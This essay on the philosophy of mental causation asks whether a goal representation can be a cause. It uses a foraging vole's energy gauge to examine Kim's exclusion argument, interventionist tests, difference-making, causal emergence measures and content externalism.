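# Whether an internal representation of a goal can be a cause in its own right

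## The question and the concepts it needs

The philosophy of mental causation studies how beliefs, desires and other mental states bring about behaviour. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body that it could not touch. Most philosophers no longer believe in souls, but the problem of mental causation remains, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) recounts. If a mental state is a physical state of the brain, there is no special mystery about how it moves an arm, but it is much less clear that it moves the arm because of what it represents.

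An animal, a person or an artificial network may have an internal state that stands for an outcome to bring about, or for how well the agent is doing. The state consists of matter, and the matter seems to do all the causing. Whether the state is correct depends on how it compares with something outside it, and philosophers disagree about whether such a relation can cause anything. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Jaegwon Kim (2005) argues that agency and knowledge both depend on mental states having effects, because people act only if their intentions move their limbs, and memory and reasoning are causal processes.

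### A forager and its gauge

Suppose a vole has to find food every day, and a group of neurons in its brain acts as a gauge, firing at a rate that normally follows its energy reserves. Let x be the gauge's reading on a scale from 0 to 100, and let f be the vole's actual reserves on the same scale. When x drops below about 40, the vole leaves its burrow more often and goes further into open ground, where there are owls. Real animals have many such gauges that interact, but this example needs only one.

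The *vehicle* is the firing itself, a physical process with a place and a rate. The *content* is what the firing stands for, here, that reserves are at a certain level. The *target* is the reserves themselves, the fat and sugar in the vole's body, whose level makes the reading right or wrong. The target lies outside the vehicle, though in this example it is inside the animal. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, treats content and target as separate things, and error is hard to describe without both. A reading of 70 has the same content whether the reserves are at 70 or at 20, but it is wrong only in the second case. The philosopher Egan, discussing Nicholas Shea's work on representation, describes a representation in similar terms, as a vehicle with a content or correctness condition.

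*Accuracy*, or C, is how closely x matches f over time. One crude measure is the average gap between the two over a month. Accuracy has to be measured over time because a gauge jammed at 50 will match the reserves perfectly whenever they pass through 50. It is a relation between x and f, not a property of either alone. Suppose a parasite drains the vole's reserves from 70 to 20 and also blocks the signal that would have lowered the gauge. The gauge was accurate last week and is now badly off, even though the vehicle has not changed and its neurons are firing exactly as before.

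The variable x estimates the vole's current reserves. The vole may also represent a level of reserves to be reached. Suppose a second circuit holds a fixed value of 60, compares x with it, and drives the vole to forage until x reaches 60. This value represents a state of the reserves that the vole's behaviour tends to bring about. If the reserves never rise above 35 in a hard winter, the value of 60 is unfulfilled rather than inaccurate, because it doesn't describe the current reserves.

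The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science follows the philosopher Ruth Millikan in making the same distinction between indicative content, which informs its receiver, and imperative content, which gets the receiver to make the content true. Some representations have both kinds of content, and Millikan calls these "pushmi-pullyu" representations. A gauge connected directly to the vole's legs might well be one, since a low reading would mean both "reserves are low" and "go and eat".

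The target of an estimate exists now and can have helped to produce the reading, but the outcome that a goal represents lies in the future and may never happen. That outcome therefore cannot be among the causes of what the vole does tonight. Anyone who wants to show that a goal is a cause has to identify something else that exists now or existed earlier. One candidate is the accuracy of an estimate.

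### Causes, spare causes and idle ones

Everyone in this dispute accepts that the vole's neurons help to move its legs. They disagree about which of the neurons' properties matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* distinguishes the efficacy of events from the relevance of their properties. When someone slips on a yellow banana peel, the peel's slipperiness is relevant to the fall, but its color is not. The philosopher Fred Dretske gives an example closer to the vole's case. A soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The sound has a meaning, but its pitch and loudness break the glass, which would have broken even if the word had meant something else. The worry is that the content of the vole's gauge is as irrelevant to the vole's movement as the meaning of the soprano's word is to the breaking of the glass.

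Something is *epiphenomenal* if it has causes but causes nothing itself. Traditional epiphenomenalism holds that the body produces mental events and that these cause nothing, not even one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mind on this view to a shadow cast by the body, but notes that the comparison is inexact because shadows do have effects, such as darkening the ground. The form relevant here is more modest, and holds that mental events are causes but that their content plays no part in what they cause.

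The main reason for holding that view is *physical closure*, the thesis that every physical effect that has a sufficient cause has a sufficient physical cause. (A sufficient cause is enough, in the circumstances, to produce the effect.) If closure is true, an investigator who traces the vole's dash back through muscles and motor nerves to the gauge will never reach a gap that only something non-physical can fill. The usual argument for closure is that, although physics has many gaps, physicists have so far never needed a mental event to close one. This argument is empirical, and not everyone accepts it. Emergentists, who hold that some wholes have causal powers that their parts do not determine, generally reject closure.

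Closure guarantees that a physical event with a non-physical cause also has a physical one. As Kim notes, it does not by itself exclude the non-physical cause, though some philosophers use the word for a stronger thesis that does. The event then seems to have one cause too many, which raises the possibility of *overdetermination*, where one effect has two separate causes, each sufficient without the other. The standard example is two assassins who fire at the same moment, each hitting the victim with a bullet that would have killed on its own.

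Other cases are easily mistaken for overdetermination. *The Exclusion Problem* (Kroedel 2019) gives two conditions that any case of overdetermination must meet: the effect would still have followed if the first cause had occurred without the second, and if the second had occurred without the first. The assassins meet both conditions. A jury of two that must be unanimous does not, because both votes help to send the defendant to prison but neither would have been enough alone. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer 2003) also sets aside preemption, in which there is a backup cause but only one of the two causes produces the effect, as when the first bullet kills before the second arrives.

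An event can occasionally have two independent sufficient causes, as when two assassins each fire a fatal shot at the same moment. But many philosophers find it incredible that every deliberate act should have two such causes that always happen to agree. In his best-known argument, Kim combines this thought with closure to conclude that a mental cause distinct from the physical one would contribute nothing to the act.

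### Testing for a cause

All of this presupposes some way to tell causes from things that merely accompany them. A low barometer reading is a good sign of a storm, because low atmospheric pressure produces both, yet the barometer does not bring the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to explain the *intervention* test. The idea is that one variable causes another if changing the first from outside, in the right way, would change the second. Write B for the barometer reading and S for the storm. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl,

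P(S | B = low) ≠ P(S), but P(S | do(B = low)) = P(S).

In the first half, someone sees a low reading and rightly expects rain. In the second half, "do" means that someone has turned the needle by hand. The reading then no longer depends on the pressure, so it is not evidence about the weather.

The phrase "in the right way" is important, and the philosopher James Woodward has spelled it out in four conditions. Suppose experimenters slow the gauge neurons with an electrode to find out whether x causes foraging.

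1. The electrode alone must set x, overriding the signals that normally do.
2. It must not affect foraging by some other route. If it hurts, and the pain drives the vole out of its burrow, the result is worthless, in the same way that a placebo effect can spoil a drug trial.
3. The decision to switch it on must not come from something that affects foraging separately. Experimenters who worked only on warm evenings, when voles go out anyway, would break this rule.
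4. Other causes of foraging, such as darkness or the smell of a predator, must stay as they were.

If the vole still goes out more when x is low, then x is a cause of its foraging. These conditions themselves mention causes, so the test cannot define causation in non-causal terms. It is still informative because experimenters can check the conditions without already knowing whether x causes foraging.

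Other accounts of causation sometimes disagree with this one. The simplest counterfactual account counts c as a cause of e if e would not have occurred without c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* calls David Lewis's 1973 theory the best known counterfactual theory. Unlike the intervention test, the simple version does not specify how the cause comes to be absent. It also has trouble with the assassins, because the victim would still have died if either one had held fire. Neither shot is therefore a cause, and Schaffer points out that on this account only the two shots together can be. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail on at least one of a set of standard puzzles that includes this one.

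Energy-transfer accounts require a cause to pass energy, momentum or some other conserved quantity to its effect along a continuous path, as one pool ball does to another. On that view, a gardener who forgets to water a plant does not cause its death, because nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. On the intervention test, the gardener does cause it, since watering would have saved the plant. Mechanistic accounts require an organised chain of parts and activities running from cause to effect. Such a chain is easy to find for the vole's neurons, but it is harder to say what would count as one for the accuracy of their firing.

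The choice between these accounts can settle the question before anyone has studied an animal. A match between a firing rate and a store of fat transmits no energy, so accuracy cannot be a cause on an energy-transfer account. Kim's notion of causation is also demanding. It requires one event to produce another, which Kim regards as in many ways stronger than counterfactual dependence. Raatikainen (2018), in *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation*, replies that Kim's argument and its premises do not fit well with any systematic account of causation. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation, as opposed to many ways in which events can be connected. The intervention test seems the best place to start, since it applies to real experiments and does not exclude relations by definition.

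### Two questions in one

The question "Can a goal be a cause in its own right?" combines two questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

One of them is about levels. Many different patterns of firing can produce a reading of 20, since different neurons in the group may fire while the overall rate stays the same. The pattern that produces the reading on a given occasion is its *realizer*. Does the reading do anything that its realizer does not? This question has little to do with representation, since it would arise even if the vole's gauge stood for nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same doubt applies to any property that different physical states can realize, including the properties that biologists and geologists study.

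The other question is whether it makes any causal difference that x stands for the reserves, or that x is right about them. The difficulty is that causes seem to work through what they are like in themselves, and both of these facts involve something beyond x. According to *externalism about content*, even what a state stands for depends partly on the agent's surroundings or history. Whether x is right about the reserves depends on the reserves themselves, even if externalism is false.

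Suppose experiments give the most favourable answer possible to the question about levels. When experimenters shuffle which neurons fire but keep the rate fixed, the vole forages as before, and when they change the rate, its foraging changes. It would be reasonable to conclude that the reading makes the difference, rather than the particular pattern of firing, though whether Kim's argument allows this is a separate question. Now compare two voles whose gauges both read 20. The first has reserves of 20. The second has reserves of 70 and a damaged nerve that holds its gauge down. If they are otherwise alike, they leave their burrows at the same hour and go equally far. The reading drives both voles, though it is right in one and wrong in the other, so it can be a cause at its own level even if its accuracy has no effect on what they do.

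The independence also holds in the other direction. A philosopher who thinks that the reading is identical to its realizer will say that there is no extra cause at the higher level. But the two voles still have the same firing and different relations to the reserves, so the question about that relation remains open.

It is also harder to test. Experimenters can set x with an electrode, but at any given moment they can change the match between x and f only by changing x or f, and either change has other effects. Feeding the second vole less would make the gauge more accurate by bringing f down towards x, but it would also make the vole thinner. If the vole then died, it would be hard to show that the gauge's accuracy, rather than the loss of fat, was the cause.

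Still, the two voles soon differ. The one with the damaged nerve keeps risking owls to get food it does not need. Another vole, with its gauge stuck at 90, would stay home and starve. Over a season, voles with accurate gauges should tend to outlive the rest, so accuracy starts to look like a cause. The biophysicist J. H. van Hateren makes a similar claim about an internal process that mimics an organism's own fitness, its propensity to survive and reproduce. The obvious reply is that x and f are both physical and together already account for every death. If so, the match has the same problem as the reading did, because it must have an effect that its parts do not already produce.

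## Whether the physical state leaves the goal nothing to do

Suppose the vole's gauge reads 45 tonight and the second circuit holds the value 60, so the vole leaves its burrow to forage. If the circuit had held 30, the vole would have stayed in. The goal state, G, is the state of holding the value 60, and P is the pattern of firing that realizes it tonight. According to Kim's exclusion argument, if G and P are distinct, P causes the vole to leave and G contributes nothing further.

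Bennett (2007), in *Exclusion Again*, presents the argument as five claims that cannot all be true. Applied to the vole, they are:

1. Distinctness: G is not the same thing as P.
2. Completeness: the movement has a sufficient physical cause, here P.
3. Efficacy: G causes the movement, and does so because it is a goal of 60.
4. No overdetermination: the movement does not have two causes in the way that the death of the assassins' victim does.
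5. Exclusion: an effect has only one sufficient cause unless it is overdetermined.

If P is sufficient and the movement is not overdetermined, Exclusion implies that G cannot be a second sufficient cause. Anyone who keeps Distinctness must then give up Efficacy and accept that G does not cause the movement. The argument doesn't depend on any defect in G itself. Bennett compares the problem to that of a skilled worker who can't find a vacancy.

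The main argument for distinctness is that different physical states can realize the same mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a human and a shark that both want fish. The shark is hungry without having the human's kind of neural activity, so hunger cannot be identical to that activity. Completeness is the weak form of physical closure given earlier, since the stronger form would rule out G before the argument began.

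Kim's exclusion principle applies to causes that occur at the same time, because successive causes in a chain don't overdetermine their effect. A match can be sufficient for a lit fuse, and the lit fuse for an explosion, without the explosion being overdetermined. A broader version of the principle rules out even a partial cause alongside a sufficient one, so a defender of G can't reply that G merely helps.

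P does not come before G, so they are not successive links in a chain where P produces G and G then produces the movement. *The Material Mind*, a book by a defender of emergent mental properties, compares two kinds of dependence. A spider makes a web, which then exists independently and can outlast the spider. The electrons in a piece of metal fix its conductivity at the moment the metal has it, and the conductivity cannot outlast them. *The Material Mind* argues that mental states depend on the brain as conductivity depends on electrons. If so, P realizes G without causing it, and the two occur together.

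Kim extends the argument to one mental state causing another. Suppose G makes the vole recall where it buried some seeds. The recollection has its own realizer, a pattern of firing Q, which is enough to make the recollection present at that moment whatever happened a second earlier. So G can bring about the recollection only by bringing about Q. But Q is physical, and P is already sufficient for it, so the exclusion argument applies again. If Kim is right, the goal cannot cause even a memory, and it does not help to say that goals cause only other thoughts while the brain moves the muscles.

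Each of the five claims has been denied in at least one reply. Epiphenomenalists deny Efficacy and accept the conclusion. Strong emergentists deny Completeness. Van Hateren also denies it, for reasons related to the fitness theory. The replies below keep both Efficacy and Completeness.

### Making the goal and the firing one thing

The simplest reply is that G is identical to P, so there is only one cause and nothing for it to compete with. Kim and several others answer the point about sharks by denying that there is such a thing as hunger in general. On their view, there is only hunger-in-voles and hunger-in-sharks, each identical to a different physical state. The drawback, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the word "hunger" then no longer picks out a single natural kind.

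In the vole, the goal may have to be split more finely than by species, because different neurons in the second circuit may hold the value 60 on different nights. A goal-in-this-vole-on-Tuesday would be identical to its realizer, but a psychologist could do little with it, because most generalizations about goals concern what stays the same while the neurons vary.

Another version of the identity reply avoids splitting the kind by distinguishing a type, which many animals can share, from a trope, which is a single instance of a property, such as this circuit's condition tonight. The trope is the cause, and it falls under two types, one mental and one physical. Voles and sharks can then share a type even though their tropes differ. Critics still ask whether the trope moves the vole because it is a goal or only because it is a pattern of firing. Defenders of tropes may reject the question on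 the grounds that a trope has no further properties, so there can't be one that is responsible for the effect and another that isn't. That answer keeps G as a cause, but it doesn't explain why its being a goal should matter.

### What the goal might inherit

Stephen Yablo proposed a closer tie that stops short of identity. A trainer teaches a pigeon, Sophie, to peck at red things and nothing else, and she pecks when shown a scarlet target. Scarlet is a *determinate* of the *determinable* red, meaning a more specific way of being red. The target's being scarlet was enough to make Sophie peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red was irrelevant. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo prefers red as the cause. Citing scarlet is too specific, because it hides the fact that Sophie would also have pecked at a crimson target. If P is related to G as scarlet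 is to red, then P does not exclude G, and G may be the better candidate for the cause.

The main objection is that P is not related to G in that way. *Crimson brain, red mind* lists three requirements that the mental–physical relation fails to meet. Determinates of the same determinable must exclude one another, no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable, and a determinate and its determinable must belong to the same series of wider and narrower properties. The vole's case fails the third requirement. A goal of 60.2 is a more specific way of having a goal of about 60, but using one set of neurons rather than another does not make the goal more specific. Scarlet and crimson, by contrast, differ in hue, brightness and saturation, the same respects in which red differs from blue. The pigeon is still a clear case in which one property is sufficient for an effect and a distinct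 property is also relevant to it, so Exclusion cannot be true of every pair of properties.

Jessica Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker connect G and P in a more general way. On their view, G's causal powers are a proper subset of P's, so P can do everything G can do and more. For instance, P might be able to produce a particular trace on an electrode that another realizer of the same goal would not. When the vole leaves its burrow, G and P both exercise the same power. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, compares this with two children who hold hands and together throw a single rock through a window. Only one rock hits the window, so its breaking is not overdetermined.

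Bennett doubts that the solution is as easy as it looks. For it to work, G and P must share a power that is literally one and the same. It is not enough for G to have fewer powers than P, since a rock has fewer powers than a phone and the two can still overdetermine the breaking of a window. Exactly similar powers are not enough either, because two children can overdetermine the breaking by throwing indistinguishable rocks at the same spot. Powers must therefore be things that one can count and track, but Wilson says that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature contributes to an effect. Bennett does not claim that the two views are incompatible, but thinks that someone still has to show how Wilson can hold both.

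The subset view also describes how G could cause the movement without competing with P, but gives no independent reason to believe that G has any powers. Wilson defines weak emergence so that an emergent state has some of its base's powers, and an epiphenomenalist will deny that G is emergent in this sense.

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit give the goal a weaker role. On their view only the physical state P is efficacious, and the goal G is relevant because its presence ensures that some efficacious state or other is there. This fits the way people explain behaviour, but since G itself does no causing, critics have suspected that the view is a form of epiphenomenalism.

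### Two causes without a coincidence

According to autonomy replies, G and P each have their own causal role. In one version, they explain different features of the effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of hailing a cab, which a person can do in many ways. The exact state of the brain explains why the arm went up at that angle, while the belief explains why the person hailed a cab. Similarly, P would explain why the vole's left forepaw moved first, and G why the vole went out to forage.

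This division works well for explanation, but it does not remove the second cause. P produces a precise sequence of muscle contractions, and in the circumstances that sequence is already a trip out of the burrow. If G also produces the trip, the trip has two causes. Defenders of autonomy usually answer that this doubling is harmless because, unlike the assassins, G and P are not independent of each other, but they need to explain why that matters.

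Bennett offers one in *Why the exclusion problem seems intractable* (2003), using the same two conditions for overdetermination that Kroedel gives. G and P overdetermine the movement only if the vole would still have gone out if G had occurred without P, and also if P had occurred without G. Both conditionals must be more than *vacuously* true, which is all a conditional can be if its "if" clause describes something impossible. Bennett argues that a physicalist can reject the conditional about P without G, whichever way we understand P.

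Suppose first that P includes the firing, the wiring around it and everything else needed for the movement. Then P guarantees G, so P cannot occur without G and the conditional is vacuous. Now suppose that P is only the local firing, which could occur without G. Bennett's example is of C-fibres, nerve fibres that philosophers traditionally associate with pain, twitching in a petri dish. There they cause no pain, but they also don't make anyone pull a hand off a stove. Similarly, P in a dish would not be a goal and would not move a vole, so the conditional is false. On both readings the movement fails the test for overdetermination, and Exclusion is false of G and P.

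A dualist cannot use this reply, because dualists think only a contingent law connects brain states with mental states. For them, the nearest possibility in which P occurs without G is one where that law fails once and everything physical stays the same. The vole's legs would then move as before, so the conditional is true. Bennett concludes that the exclusion argument troubles dualists who accept Completeness far more than it troubles physicalists, including physicalists who accept Distinctness.

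A supposed counterexample to the test involves two assassins. The second fires at the victim only after seeing the first fire, and otherwise fires into the air. Both bullets arrive together. If the second assassin had fired and the first had not, the victim would have lived, yet the death looks overdetermined. Bennett answers that the relevant cause is the second assassin's firing *at the victim*, which would have been fatal on its own.

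A more serious worry is that the conditions that make P a goal may differ from those that let P move the vole. Suppose a surgeon cuts the link between the goal circuit and the gauge, and wires the goal neurons straight to the legs. P still occurs and the vole still goes out, but nothing compares P with x, so it is doubtful that P is still a goal. To reject the conditional, Bennett has to say that this case is a more remote possibility than the petri dish, and it isn't obvious why it would be. Even if the test succeeds, it shows only that G would not be a surplus cause. Bennett accepts this, because refuting an argument that G is idle doesn't require proving that G causes anything.

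### An experiment that nobody can run

The intervention test seems to offer such a proof. Experimenters could retune the second circuit from 60 to 30 while the gauge still reads 45 and see whether the vole stays home. If it does, G appears to be a cause of the vole's going out. Several philosophers, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, have hoped to settle the exclusion problem with this kind of evidence rather than metaphysics.

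Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argued that Woodward's test in its original form gives the opposite result. A proper intervention on G must not affect the movement by any route that bypasses G. If G and P are distinct, and P causes the movement, then the route through P bypasses G. The experimenters would therefore have to change G while P stays the same, which is impossible because the goal cannot change unless something in the firing that realizes it changes too. So no proper intervention on G is possible, and G is not a cause on Woodward's original definition. Baumgartner's argument does not need Kim's ban on overdetermination.

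Baumgartner's *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible* shows why leaving P out of the list of variables, so that only G and the movement remain, fails. Woodward's conditions require an intervention to be independent of all other causes of the effect, including unlisted ones. Relaxing them to cover only listed causes would make the test useless. For example, the experimenters described earlier switched on their electrode only on warm evenings, when voles go out anyway. If warmth is not on the list, the electrode counts as a proper intervention, and the test wrongly attributes the effect of the warmth to the electrode.

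In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) argues that exclusion arguments, including Baumgartner's, hold fixed things that an experimenter should not control for. Total cholesterol, for example, is the sum of high-density cholesterol, which protects against heart disease, and low-density cholesterol, which promotes it. Nobody can change the total while holding both kinds fixed, but that does not show that the total has no effect on the heart. Similarly, a medical researcher cannot vary whether patients take a drug while holding the drug's chemistry fixed, but no researcher would infer from this that the drug is useless.

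Woodward therefore revises the test. An intervention on G may also change P and anything that P causes. The experimenters must still hold fixed the ordinary rival causes, such as darkness and the smell of owls. On the revised test, retuning the circuit is a valid intervention, and if the vole then stays at home, G is a cause of its going out.

One of Baumgartner's two main objections to the revised test is that the analogies do not hold. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two kinds, and the medical researcher assumes that the drug works through its chemistry. Each case has only one causal route, which the researcher can describe in more or less detail. Someone who says that G is distinct from P and has causal powers of its own is claiming that there may be two routes. If there are two, the change in P could be keeping the vole at home, and the experiment would not reveal it.

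The other objection is that the revised test cannot come out against G. Compare two hypotheses:

- P causes the vole to go out, and so does G.
- P causes the vole to go out, and G merely accompanies P.

The hypothesis that G is a cause and the hypothesis that it is not differ in their predictions about only one experiment, in which someone changes G and leaves P alone, and nobody can carry it out. Whenever retuning the circuit changes the behaviour, the revised test favours the first hypothesis, though the data fit the second equally well. Woodward responds that if no possible manipulation distinguishes the two hypotheses, they describe the same causal facts. But in that case, as Baumgartner points out, drawing an arrow from G to the movement is just a convention. One could as easily adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would leave out the arrow from G.

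The revised test shows that, in practice, someone can change what the vole does by changing its goal, whichever neurons hold the new value. The test leaves open whether G adds anything to what P does.

More recent work has questioned assumptions that both sides share. Gebharter (2024) examines the premise that the mental state never changes without a change in the physical one. If that link were only probabilistic, G could sometimes change while P stayed the same, and the otherwise impossible experiment would become possible. Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, argues that the best version of interventionism makes Exclusion false. In that version, variables that necessarily go together are not allowed in the same causal model, and G is a cause if it counts as one in at least one legitimate model. But Weslake also thinks that this success reveals a weakness in interventionism, which becomes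 clear once we drop the assumption, universal in the earlier debate, that the underlying physical state is enough to fix the mental one.

### When the goal is the difference-maker

Christian List and Peter Menzies accept a principle of exclusion but argue that it can work in G's favour. They define a cause as a difference-maker. G makes the difference to the vole's going out if two things hold:

- In the nearest possible situations where G is present, the vole goes out.
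- In the nearest possible situations where G is absent, the vole does not go out.

Suppose the goal, G, meets both conditions. P meets the first, because the vole goes out when P is present. But the nearest situations in which P is absent are probably ones where a few different neurons fire and the circuit still holds 60. The vole goes out in those too, so P fails the second condition. The difference-maker is therefore G rather than P, which reverses Kim's conclusion.

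The result depends on how the animal is built. The vole's behaviour doesn't depend on which neural pattern realizes the goal, because any pattern that holds 60 has the same effect. If the legs instead responded only to the exact pattern P, then in some of the nearest situations where the goal was present, a slightly different pattern would hold it and the vole would stay in. G would then fail the first condition, and P would be the difference-maker. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks only at scarlet, the target's redness is not what makes the difference. Experimenters can test which kind of animal they have by changing the neural pattern while keeping the value fixed.

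On David Lewis's standard account of "nearest", the actual situation is always the single nearest one to itself, so the first condition would be trivially true whenever G and the movement both occur. To avoid this, List and Menzies need nearby variations to count as equally near. Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, objects that this adds a free parameter that they do not explain, which is how much the firing may vary before a situation stops being one of the nearest. A narrow limit may leave only P itself, while a wide one may include patterns that fail to move the legs.

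Others object to the claim that P is not a cause. *Difference-Making, Closure, and Exclusion* points out that evidence for sufficient physical conditions also appears to be evidence for physical causes. A neuroscientist who traces the vole's movement back to P seems to have found one of its causes, even if the description is more detailed than necessary. In *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014), Woodward also disagrees with Menzies about the role of proportionality, the matching of a cause's level of detail to its effect, in defining causation. It seems safer to treat proportionality as a guide to choosing among causes. P and G can then both be causes, and G is usually the one worth mentioning.

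### Measuring causation at different scales

In 2013 the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi, introduced a theory of *causal emergence*, an attempt to quantify the idea that a coarser description can capture causes better than a finer one. Its original measure, effective information, is how much one learns about a system's next state by setting its present one. To calculate it, the experimenter sets the system to each of its states equally often, then takes the overall uncertainty about the next state and subtracts the average uncertainty that remains once the chosen state is known.

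A simple example is a system with four states, A, B, C and D. From A, B or C it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and from D it always stays at D.

| State now | Next A | Next B | Next C | Next D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter chooses each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the overall uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. After A, B or C, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, and after D it is zero. The average is (3 × 1.585 + 0) / 4, or about 1.19 bits. Effective information at the fine level is therefore about 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

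If A, B and C are grouped into a single state, the system has two states, and each always leads to itself. If the experimenter chooses each half of the time, the overall uncertainty about the next state is 1 bit, and none remains once the choice is known, so effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has more effective information than the fine one, although it contains less detail. Hoel compares this to error correction. Grouping the states removes the noise among them, much as the average rate of a group of neurons can be steady while each neuron is erratic.

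The usual objection is that the gain comes from how the experimenter samples the states. The fine-level experimenter chose D a quarter of the time, while the coarse-level one chose it half the time. Suppose the fine-level experimenter also chooses D half the time, and A, B and C a sixth of the time each. The overall uncertainty is then about 1.79 bits and the average remaining uncertainty about 0.79, which leaves exactly 1 bit and removes the coarse level's 0.19-bit advantage. Critics take this to show that effective information measures how well a description suits a particular scheme of interventions, rather than an amount of causation that exists only at the higher level. The gain also requires noise, or several states that lead to the same one. If every fine-level state led to a different state with certainty, no grouping could increase effective information.

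Hoel has since changed the theory, partly to meet earlier criticisms. The Intrinsic Perspective's *I Figured Out How to Engineer Emergence* (2025) presents a version developed with Abel Jansma. It scores each scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting *degeneracy* from *determinism*. Determinism is high when a state reliably leads to one particular next state, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same one. The four-state system scores about 0.41 at the fine level and 1 when the three states are grouped. Four states can be grouped in fifteen ways, and Hoel and Jansma check each scale against those beneath it to see whether it adds anything. In their six-state example, only four scales above the finest one do.

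Hoel means this to answer the exclusion problem. If every scale causes everything, effects are hugely overdetermined, and if only the finest scale causes anything, most of science describes things that have no effects. Hoel instead divides the causal contribution among the scales that add to it. However, the new score depends on how much information each description could carry. With the sampling adjusted as before, the fine level, which has four states, carries 1 bit out of a possible 2 and scores 0.5, while the coarse level, which has two states, carries 1 out of a possible 1 and scores 1. The coarse description uses its capacity more fully, but both carry the same bit. Kim could accept all of these figures and add that the fine-level table already determines the coarse one. The measure is more useful for finding the scale at which control is most reliable, which for a noisy brain may well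 be the scale of goals.

### A gauge that is right or wrong

All of these replies depend on a close tie between G and P, in which the goal is identical to the firing, shares its powers, or cannot change without it. The accuracy of the vole's gauge has no such tie to the gauge's firing, as the two voles with the same reading showed. The firing does not realize the accuracy, so the accuracy cannot inherit the firing's powers.

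## How content that depends on the outside world could matter

If externalism about content is true, what the vole's gauge stands for can change while its firing stays the same. This raises a doubt about content that has nothing to do with levels:

1. A cause acts through properties that are present where and when it acts.
2. The content of a representation depends partly on relations to things that are elsewhere or in the past.
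3. So a representation does not act through its content.

If the conclusion is right, the firing and the reading of 20 can both still cause the vole to move, but the fact that the reading stands for the vole's reserves is not a cause of the movement.

Dretske illustrated the argument with a vending machine that releases a drink when a customer puts in a quarter. The coin is a genuine quarter because a United States mint made it, far away and years ago. But the machine responds only to the coin's physical properties, so a perfect counterfeit would release the same drink. The worry is that a belief's content likewise makes no difference to what the belief causes.

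In a similar example from Dretske, a soprano's singing breaks a glass because of its pitch, not its meaning. But the meaning of a sung word has no regular connection with its pitch, whereas coins of the right size and weight are almost always quarters, and the machine's designers relied on that. Content is more like the coin's value, because an animal's internal states usually vary with the things they stand for. Dretske wanted more than this correlation. According to *Dretske and the causality of reasons*, he held that meaning as such must be causally relevant to behaviour.

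### Duplicates in different surroundings

The best-known arguments for externalism compare people who are physically alike but live in different places. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* credits these "Twin Earth" thought experiments to Hilary Putnam, Tyler Burge and others. Suppose someone sees that the water in a bucket is frozen and puts the bucket over a fire. PhilArchive's introduction to the problem explains that a physically identical twin might live on a planet where a different substance looks and behaves like water. The twin's thought is about that substance, but the twin lifts the bucket with exactly the same movements.

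Burge's cases vary the social surroundings instead. In *It Is What You Think*, Lalor (1997) describes a man called Thrifty Theo who wants to buy briquets for his grill. Theo doesn't know that briquets are compressed coal dust, and relies on dealers who do. If his community had used the word for something made of another substance, he would have wanted that, even though nothing inside him would have been different.

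The vole's reserves are inside its body, so an exact duplicate of the whole animal would have the same reserves, but the brain alone can be duplicated. A second species might have gauge neurons that are wired to the legs in the same way but have always received their input from an organ that tracks body water instead of fat. If both gauges read 20 tonight, the same neurons fire, the same signals reach the muscles, and both animals leave their burrows. An externalist will say that one gauge stands for low fat and the other for low water, so one reading may be right while the other is wrong.

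The case against content seems stronger than the exclusion argument's case against the goal G. No experiment could show that G had no effect, because nobody could change G while keeping its realizer P fixed. But the two voles have the same firing and different content, and they move in the same way. *Why broad content can't influence behaviour* (Gaukroger, 2017) examines this form of argument, in which the fact that behaviour would not vary with relational properties alone is taken to show that they have no power over it.

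The philosopher O’Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?* (2015), turns the difficulty into three theses, each of them widely accepted:

- Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their content.
- The intrinsic properties of the brain, those it has whatever its surroundings, do not determine that content.
- The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

O'Brien calls the conflict among these theses the content causation problem. Koch's commentary, *Does Resemblance Really Matter?*, points out that they are not strictly inconsistent. Content and neural firing might belong to two correct descriptions of the same behaviour, neither of which can be translated into the other. The theses conflict only if we also assume that mental causes must reduce to the physical causes already found in the brain. A physicalist has reason to accept something like this assumption, but it brings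 back the question about levels that the problem seemed to avoid.

### Whether a cause has to be local

A common reply is that relations obviously cause things. A key opens a door because it fits the lock, and fitting is a relation. Newman (2006) rejects such appeals to everyday examples in defences of externalism as fallacious. The key example does refute the claim that no relation can be a cause. But the key and the lock are both at the door, whereas the mint is not at the vending machine, so a defender of the argument can restrict it to relations with absent things.

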